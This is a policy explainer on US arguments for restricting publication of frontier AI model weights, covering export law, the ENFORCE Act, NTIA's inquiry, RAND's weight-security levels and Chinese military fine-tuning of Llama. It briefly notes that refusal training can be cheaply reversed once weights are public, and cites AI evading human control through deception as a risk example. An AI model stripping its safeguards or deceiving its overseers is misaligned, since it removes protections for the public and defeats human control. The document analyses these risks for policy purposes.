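# National-Security Arguments for Limiting the Release of Frontier AI Model Weights

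## Open model weights and the calls to limit their release

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable at a given time, consists mostly of a very large file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish this file for anyone to download, while others keep it on servers they control and sell access. Since about 2023, some US think-tank analysts and members of Congress have argued that publishing the weights of the most capable American models gives China capabilities it could not easily build itself, and that the government should be able to stop publication. When the argument was first made, the leading open models were American. By late 2026 the leading ones were Chinese, and much of the concern in Washington had shifted to the American companies that use them.

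A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers, and calculates a probability for each token, or fragment of text, that might come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. A shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then shapes how the model responds to instructions, including which ones it refuses. Fine-tuning changes the same weights, so anyone who has them can fine-tune the model further.

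Anyone who obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens of use.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, avoids the looser term "open source" because many releases called that leave out the training data or the code. Without those, a user can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

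### What a developer gives up and what users gain

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through machines the developer controls. Caleb Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to a federal inquiry, writes that the developer can therefore filter harmful requests, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and cut off a user. None of these controls apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on other hardware. The filters are separate programs and don't come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests does, but Withers notes that fine-tuning has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities, and that a user can reverse the fine-tuning at fairly low cost. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for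 a harmless purpose.

Publication is also irreversible. If someone finds a way to elicit a dangerous ability from a hosted model a year after its release, the developer can patch the service or shut it down. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither to copies that others have already downloaded. Licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it.

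How much control a developer loses by releasing weights depends on how well its hosted controls worked. Masao Dahlgren's (2024) *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that people still misuse closed models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar point, that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders never see. Open and closed release therefore differ in degree on monitoring and filtering, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model and cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

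Withers mentions that users can run an open model on their own infrastructure, which keeps sensitive inputs away from third parties. They can also adapt it with specialised data and protect themselves against a supplier's outage or decision to retire the product. Researchers can do work that hosted services mostly do not allow. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts research uses of AI models into eight kinds. Five require access to the weights, two mostly need it, and one does not. Those that require it include compressing a model to make it more efficient, combining it with another, and continuing its training to widen its general knowledge.

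Dahlgren applies the point about suppliers to defence procurement. The Pentagon has paid heavily for helicopters and ships when only the original manufacturer held the technical data needed for repairs. In one aircraft competition, the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder's offer on open architecture and data was incomplete. A weapon or office system built on a closed model would similarly tie the department to one vendor, while open weights would let rival contractors retune and maintain it.

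The argument from open-source software, that a program is safer when many people can inspect it, applies only partly to open model weights. Withers points out that people cannot read through weights for bugs as they can with ordinary source code, and that the largest models will not run on consumer hardware.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Proposals to "restrict open models" serve at least four different purposes, and a measure designed for one may do nothing for the others.

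The first aim, and the main subject here, is to keep American weights from China by restricting American developers who want to publish them. The clearest example is the ENFORCE Act of 2024, a bill to widen the government's export-control powers over AI systems. Its sponsors included Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They also included John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then that committee's senior Democrat. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, Krishnamoorthi said that existing law left the national-security agencies unable to keep the Chinese military, and companies under the party's direct control, from acquiring AI systems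 that could aid cyberattacks on the United States.

Keeping Chinese weights out of American systems is a separate issue, since it would restrict American users. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, are investigating companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. They wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026 and to DoorDash in July. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the two chairmen also want stronger American open-weight alternatives, so that companies do not have to choose between costly or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. That remedy works against the aim of the ENFORCE Act, because a laboratory in Beijing could download the same American models as DoorDash.

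A third group of proposals is meant to prevent misuse by anyone, whatever the model's origin. The main concern is criminals and terrorists, who may live anywhere and could use a model from any country. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as a risk assessment supports. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial stake, distinguished the risk of misuse from concerns about Chinese models. The company argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese weights would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to attempt a biological attack or a cyberattack. It asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

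The remaining aim, protecting unpublished weights from theft, is the subject of RAND's 2024 report, which people on both sides of the dispute over publishing weights could easily misread.

### Theft, and what RAND has said

Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for companies that intend to keep their weights private. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to bribed staff and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The authors sorted attackers into five classes by resources and assessed how feasible each method was for each class. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for any attacker weaker than a capable state.

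Five security levels match the five classes of attacker. A system at Security Level 1 can probably stop amateurs. Level 2 is meant to stop professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and Level 3 to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A Level 4 system should withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations, meaning those they can mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations. Each level adds measures to the one below. At Level 2 the weights sit only on servers, never on staff laptops. At Level 3 authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At Level 4 the hardware limits how fast data can leave, which effectively slows the theft of a multi-terabyte file.

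The RAND report does not argue against publishing model weights. It addresses theft, which is a problem only for a developer that has decided to keep its weights private, and it explicitly excludes models whose weights do not need protection. Once a model is public, the report says, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it." On future models, it says only that the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access. Supporters of limits can fairly cite the report's premise that whoever holds the weights can use the model almost without restraint. To conclude that a given model should stay closed, they would still have to show that the danger outweighs the benefits of publication, which the report does not attempt to do.

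Other authors published by RAND do not favour closing open models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), which CSET also lists, Daniels and Dohmen call for stronger American support for open models and for licences that let others use them freely, because they see open release as a way to counter Chinese influence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues ask for tests suited to the particular risks of open weights. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, they found one that met all four of their proposed standards. These are the authors' views, and none of the three publications sets out an institutional RAND position for or against open release.

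### Why chip controls come into it

The case for withholding weights relies on an existing policy, export controls on AI chips. An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be sent to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian and dual-use items. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment that makes them, to China. BIS classifies chips largely by processing performance, and its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips working together for months, so a country short of chips trains fewer and weaker models. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank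 that favours a hard line on China, describes the controls as meant to cause delay and raise costs. On that view, some smuggling does not defeat the controls, because smugglers cannot supply the large, steady volumes that training requires.

Chinese companies can get around the chip restrictions by renting computing time in data centres in third countries, and BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

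Published weights raise the same difficulty more acutely, because a Chinese laboratory can download the result of all that computing without buying or renting a chip for the training. It still needs chips to run and adapt the model, so the controls keep some of their force. Withers nonetheless holds that open weights "effectively circumvent" them.

### Who is asking for what

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes two camps in the American debate, one concerned with Chinese misuse of American models and the other attached to openness as a value. The people and institutions that appear most often do not fit neatly into either camp.

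Dahlgren, at CSIS, argues for openness on national-security grounds. He says restricting release could concentrate the industry in a few suppliers, and that the Pentagon should measure that harm before anyone imposes limits. He calls the evidence preliminary. In its 2025 paper, FDD calls for strict chip controls but does not ask for limits on open release. It names "model know-how", which might seem to cover weights, among the chokepoints that controls should close.

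CNAS analysts have written about the movement of AI models in both directions between the United States and China. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article from the centre published by Just Security in August 2026, is about Chinese models in America. It rejects both a ban and inaction, and calls for more evidence on the risks alongside direct action to weaken China's developers.

The same few members of Congress have backed quite different measures. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who sponsored the ENFORCE Act, also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which MeriTalk reported would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries unless they first obtain an exemption. Moolenaar has also pressed for tighter chip controls, and in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026)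 he backed a White House campaign against the theft of American models. "Theft" here often means distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights. According to its sponsors, even the ENFORCE Act would not have given BIS authority over existing systems or over advanced ones that do not threaten national security.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the most sweeping proposal. His January 2025 bill would prohibit Americans from exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there, with no exception for less capable models. The bill would still allow a domestic release that nobody in China could access, but people in China can access any weights published openly on the internet, so the export ban could come close in practice to a ban on publishing.

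Most proponents of limits ask for less than that. Withers would let American models that match or slightly exceed Chinese ones spread abroad, partly because rivals who rely on them may neglect their own models. Withers would discourage only the release of the most advanced models.

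## The argument for keeping American weights from China

The denial argument holds that withholding American weights prevents China from gaining some capabilities or delays when it gains them. Withers made a clear early version of this argument in CNAS's April 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency then running a federal inquiry into open weights. Withers does not number the argument's premises, but it depends on six, and opponents object to each.

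1. *American models are better than Chinese ones.* Without a lead there is nothing to withhold. Withers took the lead as given, and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The objection is that the lead has to lie in models that Americans would publish, since companies already withhold their closed ones. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, quotes a Meta statement that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster. By late 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

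2. *Training a rival model is expensive, and China is short of chips.* Withers expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years. The French company Mistral had published its earlier flagship models but kept its Mistral Large model closed, and its chief executive asked for patience because 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips had only got the company so far. Against this, opponents say that China has other ways to catch up. William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report, that leading Chinese and American scientists collaborate too much for anyone to shut China out.

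3. *Published weights let China skip that cost.* When BIS updated the chip controls in 2023, it gave models of this kind as examples of what the controls were for. Publishing such a model therefore works against them. NTIA adds that a Chinese company could spend the money it saved on better products, and that a government could move its subsidies to other technologies. The objection is that any one set of weights soon goes out of date, while knowledge of how to train models lasts longer and spreads by other routes.

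4. *China would use the models against American interests.* A state can also add data of its own. In 2024 models were still poor at sophisticated hacking, partly, Withers argued, because working exploits and notes on how people developed them are scarce in public training data. A state's hackers may have plenty of both. A model that looks harmless in its developer's tests could then become dangerous once a foreign agency had fine-tuned it, and Withers wanted the US government to assess regularly which adversaries hold such data. Opponents reply that the known military uses are modest and that China has other models to work with.

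5. *Release cannot be undone.* Hardly anyone disputes this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication, and looks for other points at which controls might work. Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The reply is that permanence matters less when the thing released loses its value, and Withers agrees that a model's weights count for less once someone publishes better ones.

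6. *The loss outweighs the benefits of openness.* Withers's case here is that publication gives the United States no special advantage, since people at home and abroad get the same file. A country with weaker models gains more from it, because it can use, copy and build on something better than its own. Users whom a hosted service would have cut off gain more as well. The objection is that the United States also benefits when other countries and its own armed forces build on American models, and nobody has measured either side of the balance.

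### Withers's concessions and middle course

Withers concedes that insights into architecture (the design of a model's layers) and training methods can have a more lasting effect than the weights. Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. Publishing weights reveals the architecture, so a limit on weights would protect some of this knowledge, but a company could still describe its methods in a paper. By then, the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 had stopped publishing such details, mostly for models whose weights they also kept private. If Withers is right about the lasting effect of these insights, that voluntary secrecy may have protected the American lead more than a rule on weights would.

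The other concession is that rivals who rely on American models may neglect their own, so cutting them off could push them to work harder. Withers compares this with chip exports, where American officials face the same choice between keeping a rival as a customer and forcing it to become a competitor.

Withers proposes a middle course that would hold back only models well ahead of China's. Withers reasons that releasing a model slightly better than China's best gives away little and may keep Chinese developers reliant on American designs, while releasing one far ahead could save them years. Withers adds that this approach makes sense only as long as the American lead lasts.

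Applying Withers's rule would require measuring how good Chinese models are, including unreleased ones, and repeating the measurements as the models improve. The rule would also allow more releases as China caught up. In August 2026, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented open release as an answer to Chinese open models nearing the American frontier (Fortune, 2026). Whether the rule would allow that release depends on the size of the remaining gap, and Withers does not specify how large a gap would rule out a release.

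### What Chinese military researchers built with Llama

The best-known evidence that China would put American weights to military use is a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang, published on 1 November 2024, about a system called ChatBIT. ChatBIT's six developers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They intended it for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material.

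*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports collecting about 100,000 military dialogue records online and using them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 13B but gave its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. The difference matters for policy because Meta offered the original for research and non-commercial use and it leaked online within weeks, so a ban on open publication might not have kept it out of China.

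The researchers compared ChatBIT with only one other system, Vicuna-13B, which is also a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures of how closely the wording of an answer matches that of a reference answer. These measures do not test whether an analyst would reach better conclusions with the system. Reuters also reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces that figure to a claim about Vicuna, so it does not measure ChatBIT's ability. The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but the ChatBIT paper does not say whether anyone has put the system into service.

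Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens on which developers train most models. The comparison is a weak defence because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. The Chinese researchers could use so few records because Meta had already trained the base model on about a trillion tokens. The episode therefore supports the premise that published weights save China work, but it is much weaker evidence that the result harmed the United States.

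Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, takes a more serious view and points to other projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system handled moment-to-moment tactics. In one simulation, the two systems together raised the score for jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, a weapons maker under American sanctions, worked on using Llama 2 in simulated forces for training exercises. Cheung concludes that adapted Llama models are improving China's defence capabilities, but the examples are research papers and simulations, and none shows a fielded system.

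In *Artificial Eyes*, a broader survey by the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have very likely built intelligence tools on both foreign models, including some from Meta and OpenAI, and Chinese ones, including some from Alibaba and Zhipu AI. The PLA also very likely adopted the Chinese company DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. It is unclear how well any of these tools work, and Haver warns that their makers and sellers have reason to exaggerate. If Haver is right, withholding Llama would have removed one source among several. The PLA's quick switch to a good domestic model would also suggest that any reliance on American models of the kind Withers hoped to encourage was weak, at least in the military.

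Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. In a written statement, Meta also called the alleged role of a single outdated American model "irrelevant", given that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology. Michael McCaul, however, cited the story as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act, Meyer reports.

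Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer doubts that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Still, if a fine-tuned Llama is valuable to the American military, one is probably of some use to the Chinese military too, unless the Chinese version is too old to be useful. Clegg argued more broadly that the world will settle on an open standard for AI, as it did with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States takes part, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one.

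### The NTIA inquiry and marginal risk

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and send the president a report with recommendations. The department's NTIA issued its request for comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and held two public events. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks.

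NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models and other available technology already pose. It counted a risk only if it was greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind, and greater than the risk from existing tools such as search engines and smaller AI models. The risk also had to come from future releases, beyond what models already public pose.

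By that standard, ChatBIT proves little. Its developers compared it only with another version of Llama, which doesn't show whether Llama let them do anything they could not have done with a Chinese model or a hosted service. But the standard also has a weakness, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could pass it every time while the total risk grew. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

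Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its weights are public. Opponents of limits can say that the government has no evidence for acting, and supporters can answer that if it waits for evidence, it will act too late.

NTIA weighed three policies:

| Policy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
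|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | Could slow countries of concern and other hostile users | Hinders research, may push talent and investment abroad, and fails if other countries keep publishing |
| Monitor the risks and prepare to act | Allows limits aimed at specific dangers | Costs the government money and burdens companies, especially small ones |
| Accept or promote openness | Puts the least regulatory burden on developers | Leaves the government less able to see or reduce new dangers |

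In its 30 July report, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the weights of models then available. It said the evidence was too thin to show either that limits were warranted or that they never would be. Banning releases immediately would also have cut off much of the research needed to determine whether limits were warranted.

### How NTIA treated China

NTIA's chapter on geopolitics refers to "countries of concern" and does not name China, but it describes similar dangers to those Withers describes, including the damage to chip controls. NTIA adds that open models are cheap to run and work where network connections are poor, which makes them suitable for military use.

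OpenAI told NTIA's inquiry that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model closed had helped it do so. But NTIA pointed out that these hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available. It concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to military research in countries of concern, or how they compared with those countries' domestic work.

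However, foreign developers who can build on American open models have less reason to create alternatives, and their use of American technology gives the United States more influence over international norms. South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland were supporting open models, so NTIA saw a chance to strengthen relations with them. Developing countries with access to American models might also use fewer models from countries of concern. NTIA accepted that China could gain from open American weights, but could not say how much it would gain or whether that gain would outweigh these benefits.

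### The monitoring plan and its fate

Under the plan, officials would choose specific risks, track indicators for each and set thresholds in advance for when the government should reconsider. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider responses ranging from restricting a class of models to controls elsewhere, such as limits on the sale of dangerous materials. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do all this.

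A central measure was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Since restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, a short runway leaves little time to act. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage, and in some cases require, tests of the most capable closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

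The report includes one worked example, in which a domestic attacker uses a model to make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the attacker needed and how easy the materials were to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from legally unrestricted materials, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA gave no similar example for a foreign military, and the report does not state what level of Chinese benefit would justify limiting American weights.

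President Trump revoked the order behind the plan, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, according to a law-firm note that Longterm Wiki reproduces. A further order, whose text appears on CustomsMobile, required officials to review every policy and action taken under the revoked one. It is unclear whether anyone had begun the monitoring by then, or whether the new administration formally cancelled it.

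The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NTIA a different job. The agency is to bring interested parties together to get more small and medium-sized businesses using open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The plan's stated reason, quoted by FedScoop, is that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic" value. Clegg had made a similar argument for Meta eight months earlier.

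A federal review of new frontier models followed in 2026, but American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The government has not published the framework, and which models it covers was still unclear in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If the exemption is as reported, officials review some closed models but not the American open ones, whose release they could not reverse. The review could still provide part of the early warning NTIA wanted if someone uses the results to decide about open releases.

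### The defence case for open models

Dahlgren's CSIS paper cites NTIA's findings on how openness affects American diplomacy, research and commerce, and adds the question of how it affects the Pentagon as a buyer. He bases his worry that limits would concentrate the industry on the high cost of training a large model and on the history of American aerospace and shipbuilding. Mergers in those industries came alongside a steep decline in the speed and capacity of defence production, and he cites an estimate that China now outbuilds the United States in ships by 230 to 1.

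He also makes a security argument. Contractors could use classified information to adapt an open model on the Pentagon's own computers. With a closed model, the Pentagon might have to certify both the contractor that builds the application and the company that owns the model. The large closed developers may also give little attention to some military needs. Searching a big archive by meaning, for example, relies on embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers that software can compare. Open models held most of the top places in performance rankings for that task.

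Dahlgren supports these points with interviews, two private roundtables and comparisons with earlier military purchases. He does not estimate how much money open models would save. The comparison with ships and aircraft may also be misleading, because a military can download open weights but not ships or aircraft. Open weights would widen the choice of suppliers for the PLA as well as the Pentagon.

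The conflict with Withers is limited. Document search and paperwork probably do not require the world's most capable model, and Withers's middle course would leave less advanced American models open. The two arguments conflict if the Pentagon wants frontier performance from a model that several contractors can modify, or if the prospect of restrictions discourages companies from investing in open models at all. Dahlgren also asks whether Chinese open models would replace American ones that left the market. If they did, foreign users would still have capable open models, but the Pentagon would have fewer American ones to choose from.

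## Whether export law can reach published weights

Most proposals to keep American weights from China would work through export law. That law covers private transfers of many technologies, but it mostly stops applying to a technology once someone publishes it.

### What current law exempts

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, excludes published material, meaning unclassified technology or software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists library collections, open conferences and files posted on public websites as examples. Weights that anyone may download and pass on appear to meet this test, but weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution might not.

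The exclusion has two exceptions. Export controls still cover some published encryption software, and they cover files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Because the exclusion is a regulation and not a statute, BIS could try to add a third exception for the weights of dangerous models. The gun exception is the closer precedent because it depends on what a machine can do with the file.

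A president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows controls on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. But the act does not let the president restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news reports, except those controlled under certain older export provisions. Whether weights count as informational materials is unsettled. This protection matters mainly for emergency orders, because BIS's ordinary controls rest on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

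The constitutional objection applies whichever statute the government uses. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, a kind of limit on speech that American courts rarely accept. The nearest precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

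Weights are a harder case for developers than source code. People write and read source code, whereas an automated training process produces weights and, as Withers noted, nobody can read through them for bugs. The government could argue that it is restricting a working tool. Developers could answer that researchers study weights directly and publish them to share results, so requiring a licence to publish them still restricts communication.

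### The ENFORCE Act, clause by clause

The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have removed some of the statutory obstacles. The bill, introduced in May 2024, would have amended the 2018 Act in three places and the emergency-powers statute in one.

Section 2 defines an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, and expressly includes model weights. It then defines the "covered" systems that the new powers would reach. The test is close to the one in Executive Order 14110: strong performance, whether already present or foreseeable after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security. The bill gives three examples:

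- making it much easier to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition covers a system regardless of its safeguards, which matters for open weights because users can remove a model's trained refusals. It also covers systems that can reasonably be expected to show such abilities, for instance because they resemble models in which the abilities emerged unexpectedly. It sets no threshold for computing power or cost. The Commerce Department would have had a year to replace this interim definition with its own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments.

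Section 3 lets the president control what Americans do in relation to covered systems, wherever those Americans are. Section 4 lets the president require Americans to get a Commerce licence before exporting a covered system, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". Published weights are outside BIS's present rules, but this phrase could have let BIS require licences for them. Section 4 also covers activities that may support the development, use or maintenance of a covered system, such as helping a Chinese laboratory to adapt one.

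The informational-materials provision has an exception for controlled materials. The exception refers to parts of a 1979 export law, and for one of those parts it applies only to controls that promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Section 5 of the bill would have replaced these references with the main licensing section of the 2018 Act. If Commerce had then controlled weights under that section, a developer could no longer have used the informational-materials protection against an emergency order covering them. The bill still could not have removed the First Amendment objection.

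### How the Act would have applied to a release

Suppose a laboratory in California builds a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little help. It trains the model to refuse requests to do so and plans to post the weights on a public website.

The refusals would not exclude the model from the definition, because the bill disregards safeguards and counts what the model could do after foreseeable modification. Even so, the laboratory would not have had to apply for a licence as soon as the bill became law. Under the bill, the president "may" require licences, so the administration would first have had to impose a requirement covering this kind of release.

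Once it had done so, the laboratory would have needed a licence before posting the file, because people in China could download it. The application would have been awkward to review, because officials usually look at who will receive an item, where and for what purpose, and a public download has no list of recipients. BIS could have approved worldwide publication or refused it. It could also have allowed distribution only to customers whose identity the laboratory had checked, but then the model would no longer have been open-weight.

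If BIS had refused a licence, the laboratory could have kept the weights private and sold access through a hosted service, though serving Chinese customers might also have required a licence. Giving the weights to an American university would have been easier, but export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign researcher in the United States as an export to that person's country.

### The vote and the arguments over the bill

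The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors and no action after that vote. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

McCaul compared AI's likely effect on warfare to that of the Manhattan Project. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said BIS could stop advanced chips from reaching China but lacked clear legal authority over AI systems, so American companies might unintentionally strengthen the Chinese military. He also wanted BIS to be able to stop American laboratories from working with the Chinese Communist Party.

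McCaul told the committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The bill as introduced contains no such exemption. He may have been describing the amended version, or how he expected BIS to use a discretionary power. Either way, his assurance is hard to reconcile with his later use of the ChatBIT story as a reason to pass the bill, because a law that didn't affect open models would not have kept Llama from ChatBIT's developers.

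The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, asked the committee not to advance the bill. In its letter, *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), the association argued that licensing would delay American releases and give an opening to foreign companies with fewer safety obligations. It also said there was no agreed way to measure the risks the bill described, and noted that a national commission on AI had recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but not on models.

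The association also argued that licensing suits AI badly because models constantly learn and change. This argument is weak for published weights, since a downloaded file stays the same until someone trains it further. The difficulty of measuring risk is a more serious problem, because the definition of a covered system depends entirely on what a model can do. The association wanted Congress to wait for the reporting process under Executive Order 14110 to mature, but the next administration revoked the order.

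### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon controlled some model weights without the ENFORCE Act. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, relied on the 2018 Act and created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS chose computing power as a rough proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures. If BIS read the 2018 Act correctly, McCaul's claim that it lacked authority was too broad, and the ENFORCE Act would mainly have added power over published items and the activities of Americans.

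The control required a licence to export these weights anywhere, and BIS would normally refuse one. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met security conditions and kept the weights out of China and other countries of concern. BIS justified the presumption of refusal by arguing that even one leak could do damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might permanently have the model's full abilities.

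Yet the rule exempted any weights that met the definition of "published" in section 734.7, as well as versions of published models that had received a limited amount of further training. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a large closed model to one Indian company, but not to post the same model online for everyone, including the Chinese military. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open AI development outside the controls.

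BIS justified the exemption mostly on policy grounds. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also found that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. With published weights, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products the large developers lacked the expertise to make, such as translation software. BIS described the exemption as consistent with its general practice and cited NTIA's recommendation to keep monitoring open models. It did not argue that the law prevented it from controlling them, and its reasons would have weakened as open models improved.

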